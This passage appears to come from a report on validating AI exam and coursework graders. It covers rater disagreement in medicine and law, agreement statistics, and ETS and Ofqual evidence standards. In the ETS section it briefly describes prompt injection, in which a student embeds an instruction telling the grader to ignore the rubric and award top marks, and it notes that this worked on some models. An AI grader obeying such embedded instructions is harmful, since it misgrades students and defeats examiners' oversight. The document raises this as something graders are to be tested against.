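Interventional transfer treats the physicians' rubric as correct in much the same way. If editing an answer to meet a generated criterion leaves the physicians' verdicts unchanged, Skalnes and colleagues call the criterion "irrelevant", meaning irrelevant to that rubric. The criterion might be poor, or it might cover something important that the physicians forgot.

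The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour seems to contradict itself. It gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour progress, and deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Skalnes and colleagues ignored the point values, so in their study a criterion that could save a life counts as much as a minor one.

The results also depend on the models used. GPT-5.6-Terra both wrote and edited the answers, so the gains reflect how it satisfies a criterion as well as the criterion itself. When other models wrote and edited their own answers, most showed the same difference between passing and failing, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 did not. Gemini did all the marking, and if it gave credit for a brief mention where a physician would want a proper explanation, some of the gains would be too high.

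Physicians don't always agree on such verdicts either. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether an answer met one of 34 general criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of them. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement.

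Disagreement was rare when an answer was clearly good and much more common when it was borderline. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality from the same verdicts, which by itself produces part of this pattern, but a weaker version remained after they corrected for this. The odds of disagreement also more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

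A minimally edited answer may only just satisfy a criterion, and physicians are most likely to disagree about such borderline answers. Some of the 11 per cent gain from Opus 5's rubrics could therefore depend on verdicts that a second physician would reverse.

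## Law exams and coursework where human markers disagree

HealthBench's physicians disagreed even though they were judging one criterion at a time. A law examiner turns many pages of argument into a single grade, and experts often give the same answer very different grades. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Nagl, 2026) reviews how people and language models grade written legal answers, along with the law that governs exams. Nagl found that researchers compare automatic graders with human marks that vary widely in quality, and rarely report how far the human markers agree.

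### How far apart law markers are

The oldest figures come from Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*. The same contracts question appeared in final exams at 16 American law schools, and a professor from each school graded the same 80 answers. One professor's marks had a reliability of .58, measured by the intraclass correlation. The average of all the professors' marks had a reliability of .96, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one marker's reliability is $R_1$, the average of $k$ independent markers has a reliability of

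$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

With $R_1$ at .58, two markers reach .73 and three reach .81. Nagl gives the number of professors as 17, not 16, but the formula gives .96 for either number.

Hufeld (2024) ran a similar experiment in Munich, reported in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("a different grade from every marker"). Twenty-three people marked 15 scripts from a practice exam in administrative law, and each script received 15 or 16 grades. German law exams use a scale from 0 to 18, with 4 needed to pass. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, and one script received grades from 4 to 14.

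That figure compares the most generous of about 15 markers with the harshest. Hufeld's standard deviations imply that two markers picked at random would differ by about two points. But even two points can decide whether a student passes. Four scripts had averages just below the pass mark, and 27 of their 61 marks were passes.

Hufeld's markers were volunteers with a model solution but no points scheme. In another German practice exam that Nagl cites, a points scheme reduced the spread between markers from 5.25 points to 2.94. Marks with less spread are more reliable but not necessarily more correct. If the scheme leaves out a good answer, every marker who follows it will undermark that answer.

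### High agreement from a bad grader, low agreement from a good one

Klein and Hart also had two laymen mark the contracts answers. The laymen's average marks correlated at .63 with the professors' average marks. A combination of the student's law school admission test score and the length of the answer correlated more strongly, at .68, though it ignored what the answer said.

Most studies compare an automatic grader with one or two markers, not sixteen. If the professors' errors were independent, that combination would have correlated with a single professor's marks at about .68 × √(.58/.96) = .53, compared with about .58 between two professors. A formula that took no account of the law would therefore have matched one professor nearly as well as a colleague did, although it might do worse on new answers.

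Suppose a perfect grader always gives the average mark that a very large panel of professors would give. Its correlation with one professor's marks would be only √.58 = .76, because it would not reproduce that professor's errors. A grader that had picked up the professor's habits, such as favoring long answers, could correlate better with those marks than the perfect grader does. Statistical corrections for error in human marks help with random errors, but not with habits that the markers share.

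A trial at the University of Passau shows how a human mark can make a reasonable grader look bad. Three commercial AI systems marked a practice exam in June 2026 alongside the usual human markers. The professor who had set the exam then re-marked some of the scripts with the largest gaps. The University of Passau's *Statistiken zur KI-Korrektur im Klausurenkurs* gives the marks for four of them:

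| Human marker | AI systems | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6, 7, 9 | 9 or 10 |
| 9 | 3, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8, 10, 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 6, 8, 7 | 5 or 6 |

On all four scripts, all three AI marks were closer to the professor's mark than the human marker's was. The marker who gave a 9 had awarded points for problems the student never discussed, and the one who gave a 3 had missed correct points in overlong paragraphs. If the AI systems were judged by their agreement with the human markers, all four scripts would count against them.

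These scripts can't show that the AI systems mark better in general. They were chosen for having the largest gaps, which tends to select scripts with the strangest human marks, and the university does not say whether the professor had seen the other marks first.

### Two rules that protect unusual answers

German courts have developed detailed rules for exams because these exams control who can enter a profession. Nagl describes two of these rules that matter especially for automatic grading.

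Under one rule, an examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the student has argued it consistently with weighty reasons. The rule does not determine the grade, so a defensible solution with weak arguments can still earn fewer points than a stronger one. According to the marking guide at Goethe University Frankfurt, solution outlines often contain only one possible route, and any well-reasoned solution can earn a good grade.

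The other rule is that an examiner must not penalise a later step as a new mistake if it is wrong only because of an earlier decision. The examiner still decides how much weight to give the consequences of the original error.

#### A defensible answer that the rubric misses

In an invented exam, a phone disappears from a gym locker, and students have to decide whether the gym must pay for it. According to the model solution, the gym agreed to keep members' belongings safe, so it owes compensation. A rubric built from this solution gives 4 points for finding that agreement and 6 for working out the compensation. A student needs 5 points to pass.

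Of 100 students, 96 take the same approach as the model solution. The rubric passes 60 of them and fails 36, exactly as the examiner does. The other four argue carefully that the gym only lends out empty lockers and has promised nothing, so there is no compensation to work out. The examiner finds this defensible and passes all four, but the rubric gives them 0.

The rubric's marks still match the examiner's on 96 of the 100 scripts, and kappa is 0.92. That would normally count as excellent, but every student who took the other route has wrongly failed. If the examiner had also followed the model solution rigidly, agreement would be perfect.

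The rubric needs more than an extra line for the other route. If these students can earn only the 4 points for the first question, even the best of them will fail. If the examiner scales 4 out of 4 up to 10 out of 10, a much shorter piece of work earns full marks. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for making the two routes comparable. Some exams also ask students to continue with the later questions in case their first answer is wrong. In those exams, students can still earn the other 6 points.

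#### One mistake, three lost points

Suppose another question gives one point for the day a deadline starts, one for the day it ends and one for deciding whether a claim was in time. A student picks the wrong starting day but counts correctly from there and draws the conclusion that follows. A rubric that lists only the correct dates and conclusion may take away all three points for one mistake. To follow the German rule, the grader has to check the later steps against the student's own starting day and still penalise new errors, such as miscounting the days.

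If the double penalty lowers the final grade by two points, nobody would notice it in the agreement figures, because two of Hufeld's markers usually differ by about that much. A grader can also lose agreement by avoiding double penalties, as Gemini did in the high-school mathematics study when it gave credit for steps that followed from an earlier error.

### No grader tested on either rule

Nagl lists 19 evaluations of automatic graders for legal answers and found no grader that had been tested with alternative solutions or follow-on errors. There is some evidence that alternative solutions cause problems, though. On BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases that Nagl helped to build, a model's scores correlated at .76 with the average of three human reviewers, which was within the reviewers' own disagreement. But the model differed from them most on presentation and on results that students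 had reached by a different route from the reference solution.

In a study of Thai bar exam essays, three examiners disagreed on a point that the marking rules left open. Of 26 models, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. A model whose scores follow the majority's reading will usually agree well with human marks.

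Students in the Passau trial complained about similar problems. The University of Passau's *Evaluation KI-Korrektur* summarises responses from 50 students who had received AI marks, and lists rigid adherence to the given solution among the main criticisms. One student wrote that an AI system had rejected a view that the model solution listed as defensible, then repeated the criticism at each later interim result. It is unclear from the comment whether the student also lost points each time. Another student received full marks from one system for an approach that the model solution, the human marker and the other two systems did not treat as equivalent. These are students' views of their own marks, so they can suggest what to test but can't show how often the problems occur.

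The University of Passau responded by working on the model solutions. Its *FAQ zur KI-Korrektur* says that an outline gives a much better basis for marking if it covers other routes in detail. That should help with alternatives someone has thought of, but defensible answers are protected even if nobody foresaw them.

### Checking the rubric, the grader and the examiner separately

Nagl proposes validating three things separately: whether the rubric measures what the task tests, whether the grader applies it correctly to real scripts, and whether the final grades improve once an examiner is involved. Nagl proposes this for rubrics written by a model, but it would suit any rubric.

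In the gym example, another examiner could find the fault in the rubric without using a grader. Once the rubric includes the other route, researchers can test whether the grader applies it. They can take a real answer, change its first decision and revise the later steps to match. They should decide beforehand how much the score may change. To assess the whole process, they also need to know whether an examiner who sees a proposed 0 for a defensible answer will correct it.

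Nobody has tested whether examiners catch such errors when the model is confident. Second markers tend to move towards a grade they have already seen, so Nagl advises examiners to form their own view before looking at the model's grade.

A Polish study that Nagl cites shows why it helps to keep these checks separate. A model received an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, then gave three draft judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the model applied the criteria badly or whether the criteria weren't clear enough that one fundamental error should fail the whole answer.

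Nagl also recommends comparing a generated rubric with one an expert wrote independently, without treating the expert's version as the only right answer. Someone would examine each difference before counting it as an error. This avoids a weakness of the science and health studies, where any departure from the human rubric counted against the generated one.

#### What the law requires of exam grading

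In Germany, an examiner must personally read and evaluate every script, apply the same standards to all of them, and give the essential reasons for each grade. European data protection law also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. An examiner who simply adopts a model's grade may therefore be breaking the law, even if they sign off on it.

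The EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. A university that uses such a system will have to keep its logs, inform candidates, and assign competent people with the authority to intervene to oversee it. Public universities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and candidates can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision. An amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The University of Passau limits its trials to practice exams partly because real exams fall into the high-risk category.

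An accuracy figure based on one human mark per script would have all the weaknesses described above, so a provider could report high accuracy for a grader that fails every defensible alternative answer.

### The same models at three universities

The problem extends beyond law. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them in March 2026.

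The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model. A prompt could include no rubric, a short summary of the grade boundaries or the university's full rubric. It could give no information about the usual spread of marks, give that spread, or also warn the model against bunching its marks in the middle. Finally, it could ask for a mark directly, for separate scores on each criterion first, or for a degree class first. Corsi and colleagues used 153 assignments to choose the best prompt for each model and tested it on the other 608. These are the QWK values:

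| Grader | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Average of the three | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

GPT-5.4 agreed best with the human marks at Cambridge and worst at the other two universities. Anyone who had tested it only at Cambridge would have greatly overestimated its agreement with human marks elsewhere. The mix of good and poor work differed between universities, but this explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester and Cambridge.

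The full rubrics did not make any model more accurate. Gemini's average error rose by 1.26 points out of 100, and the other two models' errors barely changed. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini had no rubric, and GPT's had only the grade boundaries. Someone choosing a prompt by its agreement with human markers would therefore have discarded the official criteria of three universities. The criteria could still be sound, since the models may have applied them badly.

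The effect of a rubric varies between models in law too. In a study of German exams that Nagl reviews, adding a grading scheme and a sample solution raised GPT-5's QWK from .58 to .91 in public law, but it lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

#### Noise in the human marks, or errors in the models

All three models bunched their marks in the middle. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The average of the three models' marks was 11.6 points too high for work that humans marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for first-class work.

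Errors in the human marks can produce part of this pattern. An assignment with a very low mark is probably weak, but it has probably also been marked too low, so even a perfect grader would tend to mark it higher. If the correlation between two human markers is $r$, a 10-point gap in one marker's grades corresponds to a gap of about $10r$ points in a perfect grader's. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 for comparable coursework and exams, which would give gaps of 4.7 to 9.3 points. The models' gaps were smaller than that, so human error probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

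All three models also marked too high, or all three too low, on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with 19 per cent if their errors had been independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias, and warn that a second model's agreement does not prove that the first is right. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester, where they agreed least with the human marks. But three accurate models would also appear to err together whenever the human mark was wrong, as in the four Passau scripts.

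Each assignment had only one official mark, so the study can't fully separate these explanations. It does give some evidence that the models and the human markers gave credit for different things. Features of the writing, together with the university, explained 38.5 per cent of the variation in the models' average marks but only 11.1 per cent of the variation in the human marks. Some of this gap is expected, because averaging removes noise from the models' marks. Sentence complexity predicted the models' marks but not the human marks, although the estimate for the human marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect of about the same size.

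#### Agreement across published studies

The range in published research is even wider. A synthesis by Li and colleagues found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97, with large differences even within single studies. Lee and colleagues (2024) obtained values from 0.03 to 0.59 with different models, prompts and sets of essays. Masikisiki and colleagues (2023) found correlations from 0.05 to 0.83, depending on the model.

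Some researchers report every result and others only the best one. Corsi and colleagues tried three models with 27 prompts, and the best of those 81 combinations could have looked good partly by luck, so they tested their chosen prompts on new assignments. Li and colleagues did not calculate an average across the 65 studies because the methods and reporting differed too much. They also found that agreement tended to be higher on standard public collections than on smaller classroom tasks, so schools have reason to be cautious about figures from those collections.

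### Making human marks a better standard

One could reply that human marks, even noisy ones, are often the best standard available. No answer key can list every good legal argument, but an experienced examiner can recognise one that nobody foresaw. German law also makes the examiner's judgment the basis of the grade, so a test that ignored it would omit part of what the grade is supposed to contain. Random errors don't make comparisons useless either, because with enough scripts a good grader should still agree with the marks more than a random one does.

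This is a good reason to keep using human marks and to collect better ones. By the formula above, using three law professors instead of one raises reliability from .58 to .81, and using five raises it to .87. A university needs five markers only for the sample of scripts on which it tests the automatic grader.

The markers have to work independently. If the second marker can see the first mark, close agreement may only mean that the second followed the first. Independent marks also provide the human comparison that Corsi and colleagues lacked. If three examiners typically differ from one another by two points and the grader differs from each of them by two points, its disagreement is no larger than theirs. The researchers should compare the grader with individual examiners, though, because it will usually agree better with the average of three examiners than one examiner agrees with another.

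Adding more markers can't remove an error that most of them share. Suppose 16 people mark one of the gym answers on the 18-point scale. Twelve follow the model solution and give it a 3, while four recognise a defensible argument and give it a 10. The average is 4.75, barely a pass, and more markers with the same habits would only make that figure more precise. A grader that gave the answer a 10 would appear more than five points too generous.

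Keeping the separate marks as well as the average is therefore useful. A split between 3 and 10 is a sign that someone should read the answer and ask the markers for their reasons. If both views are defensible, Nagl suggests accepting a set of grades instead of forcing a single one. Nagl cites research in which graders chosen by comparison with single forced labels performed up to 31 per cent worse.

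## The evidence a testing company and an exam regulator ask for

Better human marks make agreement a fairer test of a grader, but they don't show why two sets of scores agree. Casabianca and colleagues list the other evidence a testing programme should collect before it relies on scores from generative AI, meaning a model that writes a score in response to a prompt. Their employer, ETS, sells the GRE, TOEFL and Praxis tests and built the e-rater scoring engine, so it has a commercial interest in customers deciding that a cheap general-purpose model is not enough. But England's exam regulator, Ofqual, sells neither tests nor scoring, and its research reaches much the same conclusion about agreement.

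### From an answer to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats the use of a test score as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. For the balloon question, the chain could run like this:

1. From the answer to a score: the mark reflects how well the student explained why the balloon shrank.
2. From the score to similar tasks: a student who earns the mark could also explain why a bicycle tyre goes soft on a cold night.
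3. From similar tasks to the wider skill: the student can use ideas about particles in the laboratory and in later courses.
4. From the wider skill to a decision: the student is ready for the next unit, or passes the year.

Agreement with human marks is evidence only about the step from answer to score. Even if the grader and the teacher both mark every balloon answer perfectly, a student who memorised the explanation from last week's lesson will still get the mark, and may not know what happens to the tyre. The test can solve this problem by including more questions, but not by using a better grader.

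Joanna Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper Ofqual published in January 2026, sets out a version of the chain for school exams. This version starts one step earlier, with whether the task draws out the intended knowledge. The balloon question would fail at that step if most students could answer it acceptably by writing that cold things contract.

### What agreement leaves out

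Casabianca and colleagues sort their evidence under the five headings of the 2014 *Standards* (test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences) and add fairness.

Some of the evidence requires no scores. The test's owner should document how the task and the rubric follow from the definition of the construct, and experts should check that the rubric covers the content and rewards nothing irrelevant. Rubric A, which credits the word "particles", would fail at this stage despite its kappa of 0.88, because nobody could argue that the question's purpose is to elicit that word.

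Experts should also read answers at every score level and say whether each deserves its score. When most scores fall in the middle, a random sample may include only one or two answers with top scores. The experts should read odd answers too, such as those that are off topic or copy out the question.

Researchers usually calculate agreement from a single run, but a language model can give the same answer a different score the next day. Casabianca and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, and its scores still varied. A Llama model that they had trained further was perfectly consistent. Companies also withdraw the models they offer online. Testers can check for changes by scoring the same set of answers in each marking period, so that any difference must come from the model and not from a new group of students. Consistency alone is weak evidence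 that a grader is good, because a program that only searched for the word "particles" would also give the same answer the same score every time.

Comparing scores with other measures can help show what the scores reflect. Scores on the balloon question should correlate more strongly with scores on multiple-choice questions about particles than with scores on a vocabulary test. If both correlations are equally strong, the rubric may be rewarding vocabulary. Casabianca and colleagues recommend comparing these correlations with the ones that human marks produce, because human marks may have the same fault.

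#### Differences between groups

The usual statistic for subgroups is the standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{mean grader score} - \text{mean human score}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Rubric B, which credits the right explanation, shows why calculating the SMD for each group is useful. Its grader wrongly failed three answers out of 100 and wrongly passed three, so the two average scores were identical. Suppose that 20 of the students are still learning English, and that they received all three wrong failures and none of the wrong passes. The standard deviation of the marks is 0.5, so the SMD is (−3/20) / 0.5 = −0.30 for the English learners and (3/80) / 0.5 = 0.08 for everyone else, while kappa is still 0.88.

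Gaps can also depend on which answers the researchers include. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French tests, found no bias by language, gender or task in a core set of essays on which human raters agreed strongly, but it did find biases among essays on which they agreed only weakly. A fairness check that leaves out disputed answers could therefore miss the students most at risk.

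#### Effects that appear only after use

The consequences of a scoring system include what teachers start to teach, how students prepare, and who gets into a course. An agreement study that ends before anyone uses the scores can't measure these consequences. Joanna Williamson adds two slower effects. Fewer people may learn to mark well if machines do most of the marking, and exam boards may narrow what they assess to what the machines can score.

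### Why a prompted model needs more evidence

An expert can compare the features and weights of an engine like e-rater with the rubric. The engine gives essays with identical features the same score. Its designers fitted it to human ratings, so evidence about those ratings supports its scores to some extent.

A prompted model lacks all three of these supports. Its user cannot list what it responds to, may not get the same score twice, and may never have shown it a human mark. Casabianca and colleagues therefore also ask for a written case for the choice of model, a record of the prompts tried, expert review of the reasons the model gives, and a report on its original training data. They also want tests of prompt injection, in which a student writes an instruction to the grader, such as to ignore the rubric and award top marks. Prompt injection worked on some of the models they tried.

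Visible features can still be bad ones, as the BABEL essays showed, but Perelman could at least trace the essays' high scores to particular features. People have to find such faults in a prompted model by experiment.

### How much agreement is enough

Many testing programmes use thresholds that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of ETS published in 2012. (David Williamson did not write the Ofqual paper.) Their main statistical criteria are:

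- a QWK and a correlation with human scores of at least 0.70
- agreement no more than 0.10 below that between two human markers
- an SMD no larger than 0.15 overall, or 0.10 in any subgroup

At a correlation of 0.70, one set of scores accounts for about half of the variation in the other, because 0.70² is 0.49. The three researchers proposed these limits for engines that check a human marker or contribute to a joint score, and suggested that a machine marking alone might need stricter ones. According to Joanna Williamson, ETS sets no single threshold in its later guidance and expects each programme to justify its own based on the test's design and use.

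A fixed threshold makes no allowance for errors in the human marks. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, does. It measures how well the grader predicts the true score, defined as the average mark that an answer would get from a very large number of similar markers. Let $H$ be one human mark, $M$ the grader's score and $V_E$ the variance of the errors in the human marks. If those errors are random,

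$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of }(H-M)^2 - V_E}{\text{variance of } H - V_E}$$

The numerator removes the part of the disagreement that comes from the human markers, and the denominator removes their errors from the spread of marks. To estimate $V_E$, researchers need two independent human marks for some of the answers. The estimate is half the average squared difference between the two marks.

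Suppose the human marks have a variance of 1, of which 0.3 is error, and the average squared gap between grader and marker is 0.5. Without the correction, the grader appears to account for 1 − 0.5/1 = 50 per cent of the variation. The correction subtracts the error from both figures, which gives a PRMSE of 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71, so the grader accounts for 71 per cent of the variation in true scores.

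The word "true" is too strong here, because the correction does not remove errors that the markers share. If they had all passed every answer containing the word "particles" and failed the rest, Rubric A would have a PRMSE of 1.

### GPT-4 on three ETS tests

Casabianca and colleagues had GPT-4 score essays from the GRE (for graduate admissions), Praxis Core (for future teachers) and TOEFL. The essays answered 14 questions, and the researchers gave GPT-4 no marked examples. They report a total of 1,581 essays, but the samples used for their QWK figures add up to 1,172.

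| Test | Essays | QWK, GPT-4 and human | QWK, e-rater and human | Essays marked twice | Correlation, two humans | Correlation, GPT-4 and second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 275 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Praxis Core | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 269 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 123 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

On the GRE, GPT-4's agreement with human markers passed the 0.70 threshold and came within 0.10 of the markers' agreement with each other. On Praxis, it met neither standard. GPT-4 also avoided extreme scores on both exams. Its median score was one point higher than the human score for essays that people gave 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower for essays they gave 6.

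On TOEFL, the QWK of 0.55 is well below the threshold, yet GPT-4's scores correlated better with the second human marker's scores than the first human marker's did. Someone who saw only the correlations might have replaced a marker with GPT-4.

There are good reasons to distrust the higher figure. On a larger set of 339 TOEFL essays, GPT-4's correlation with the human rating was only 0.61. If two markers correlate at 0.70, even a perfect grader should correlate with one of them at only about √0.70 = 0.84. The average of GPT-4's and e-rater's scores reached 0.84 on the 123 essays. It is more likely that this small sample inflated the correlation than that two engines with QWKs of 0.55 and 0.60 combine into a perfect grader.

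Content experts also checked the three reasons GPT-4 gave for each score. Across the whole study, they judged the reasons accurate for 65 per cent of the responses they reviewed. The scores could still be right, but reasons that were inaccurate for about a third of the responses can't support an argument that GPT-4 scored the essays properly.

Much of the other evidence was missing. Nobody had scored the essays again later or compared the scores with the tests' multiple-choice sections. The samples were too small to compare subgroups, experts had not annotated answers at each score level, and there were no data on consequences. Casabianca and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to justify reporting GPT-4's scores on their own, and they would keep e-rater.

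That conclusion is convenient for ETS, but the GRE and Praxis figures support it. The TOEFL figures support it less well, because e-rater also fell short of 0.70 on that test. A current model would probably agree better with the human ratings, but a higher QWK would not supply any of the missing evidence.

### Ofqual's position

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that marking decisions require human judgment, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair. It sees a role for AI in checking human marking. Ofqual updated the policy in July 2026, but said in a notice that its approach had not changed (BATOD, *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

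Joanna Williamson writes that agreement with human marks is not enough on its own. She distinguishes four claims an exam board might make for a grader: that it predicts human marks, complements human markers, replicates what they do, or improves on them. Agreement alone supports only the first claim. Klein and Hart's formula, for example, predicted the law professors' marks fairly well, but nobody would say it replicated their judgment.

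Ofqual's rules require a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer. Joanna Williamson points out that a model might base its score on only the first half, and nobody would know without further tests. Most essays that start well also continue well, so such a grader could agree closely with human markers. An exam board could find the fault by replacing the second half of some good essays with nonsense and checking whether the scores fall.

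The paper calls for more evidence when the stakes are higher or when the machine has more influence on the final mark. It also calls for evidence from the particular qualification, with its own students and types of question, so a good result on Praxis essays would not be enough for an English school exam.

Some people in the industry want to move faster. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* (2026), from the trade body the e-Assessment Association, cites a project with more than 91 per cent agreement with moderated marks on tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses to people when its confidence was low and kept a record of each decision. Those safeguards are useful, but the agreement rate doesn't show what the system gave credit for, or how the disagreements were spread across groups of students.

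The association's better argument is that human markers get tired and their standards drift, so nobody should expect AI to be perfect. Others add that human judgment is opaque too, and that demanding a full explanation only from machines is a double standard. Joanna Williamson sets out the reply that exam boards train markers together, monitor them and check their work precisely because individuals are fallible, so the fair comparison is between two whole marking processes. On that view, an opaque grader could be acceptable, but only if the process around it catches its mistakes as well as the present process catches human markers' mistakes.

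### Prompts that start from the evidence

Evidence-centred design, developed by Robert Mislevy and colleagues, is a way of building tests. Before writing a question, the designer states what the test should show about a student, what evidence would show it, and what task would produce that evidence. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to a scoring prompt.

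The prompt defines the skill and tells the model not to reward or penalise anything else. It then gives the students' task and source text, the rubric, and instructions for arguing from evidence to a score. The model has to consider whether something other than the skill, such as copying or length, could explain the evidence. Five sample answers follow, one at each score from 0 to 4, each with an analysis of why it earned that score. The model has to report its evidence and reasoning with the score so that a person can check them.

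The researchers tested the method on 1,500 stories by American students in grades 6 to 8, with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They compared three ordinary prompting methods with versions built by evidence-centred design, and the new version had a higher QWK in all nine comparisons. These are the results for prompts with sample answers, which did best:

| Grade | Ordinary prompt | Evidence-centred prompt | Two human raters |
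|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

All three evidence-centred results are well above the 0.70 threshold. In grade 6, however, the result is 0.15 below the agreement between human raters, which is more than the 0.10 gap the 2012 criteria allow.

The new prompt also added information by explaining the score of every sample answer. Mixtral relied most on shortcuts when its examples came without explanations, so the explanations alone might account for much of the gain. The experiment can't separate their effect from that of the rest of the design.

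Xiong and colleagues designed their prompt around a validity argument but judged its success only by how closely the scores matched human scores. They report no checks for differences between groups of students, even though one of their own principles requires them. They also don't report whether experts found the model's evidence and reasoning sound, although the prompt produced the record needed to check this.

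Such a review might have started with the prompt. The rubric counts language errors that interfere with meaning, while the prompt lists errors in conventions among the factors other than writing skill that could explain the evidence. A grader could reasonably read that as an instruction to overlook errors that the rubric counts. A QWK of 0.89 doesn't show whether the grader did so, which is a question about the construct.

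### Several kinds of evidence from one set of answers

Zhao and Li came closer to the range of evidence that ETS recommends. They had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen models each score the 996 science answers three times on five dimensions, including whether the answer used the right concepts and related them correctly.

When GPT scored the answers three times, the average of the three runs had an excellent reliability of 0.977. But two runs gave an answer exactly the same total only 36 per cent of the time, and typically differed by about one point out of 20. A difference this small hardly affects the ranking of 996 answers, though it matters to a student on the borderline.

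The models also differed in severity. With the same pass mark, GPT failed 77 of the 250 answers labelled correct, and Qianwen failed 125. Qianwen also passed fewer incorrect answers, so the two models matched the official labels almost equally often. A school judging only by that agreement might regard them as interchangeable.

To test for shortcuts, Zhao and Li also scored the answers with simple programs that used only length and word overlap with the reference answer. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one. This happened 59 per cent of the time with length alone, 76 per cent with the best combination of surface features, and 91 per cent with GPT. GPT was therefore using something beyond those features, but a program with no understanding of the answers could still rank most pairs correctly.

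If people reviewed only the answers on which the three models disagreed, they would check 155 answers but miss 89 others on which all three contradicted the official label. Those 89 are about 11 per cent of the answers on which the models were unanimous. Some of the labels may be wrong, and reading the 89 answers would be a good way to find out.

The study used existing labels instead of new human marks and had no data on subgroups or consequences. Zhao and Li recommend the scores for feedback and for deciding which answers a teacher should review, but not for final high-stakes decisions.

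### A checking plan for the balloon rubric

Suppose a teacher wants a model to comment on balloon answers that students write for practice, and an exam board wants to use the same rubric in an exam that decides who passes the year. A reasonable plan for each might look like this:

| Evidence | Practice feedback | Exam that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the construct | One sentence on what the question is for, and a colleague's check of each criterion | Votes by several physics teachers on each criterion, and a list of other acceptable explanations |
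| Specially written answers | 20, as described below | Several hundred, including padded answers and attempts to instruct the grader |
| Expert review | Comments on five passed and five failed answers | Answers at every mark, including some on which grader and examiner agree |
| Repeated runs | The 20 answers, three times | A fixed model version, and the same answers scored again throughout marking |
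| Human marks | The teacher's own reading | Two independent marks on at least 500 answers from different schools |
| Other measures | None | Other questions on particles, and a vocabulary test |
| Subgroups | A few correct answers rewritten in non-native English | SMD for each group, with at least 100 students in each |
| Consequences | Whether second attempts explain more | Changes in teaching and answers after the rubric is public, and the results of appeals |

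#### For practice

The teacher writes ten correct answers and ten incorrect ones, using the word "particles" in five of each. Rubric A's grader gets ten of the 20 wrong, even though it matched 94 of 100 marks in the first class. Rubric B's grader would probably get one or two wrong.

For feedback, the comments matter more than the marks. A grader that marked accurately but gave accurate reasons only 65 per cent of the time would mislead roughly a third of the students about what to improve. The teacher should therefore read the comments as a student would and ask whether following them would lead to a better explanation.

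Checking a small sample of grades doesn't establish a low error rate. If a grader makes no mistakes on 20 randomly chosen answers, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a grader with that error rate has a 5 per cent chance of getting all 20 right (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). An error rate that high is tolerable if a student can question the grader's comment and try again.

#### For the exam

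An exam board can't accept one wrong result in seven. Ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent in the same way would take about 300 answers graded without a mistake. Rubric B's grader is wrong 6 per cent of the time, so it would fail that test and could not mark the exam alone.

In England, the board could not use the grader as the only marker if the exam belongs to a regulated qualification. It could instead have an examiner mark every answer without seeing the grader's score, and send disagreements to a senior examiner. It should also send the senior examiner a random sample of the answers on which the examiner and the grader agree, since both could be making the same mistake. The board could use the 500 answers with two independent marks to measure how far examiners differ from each other and to calculate the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE).

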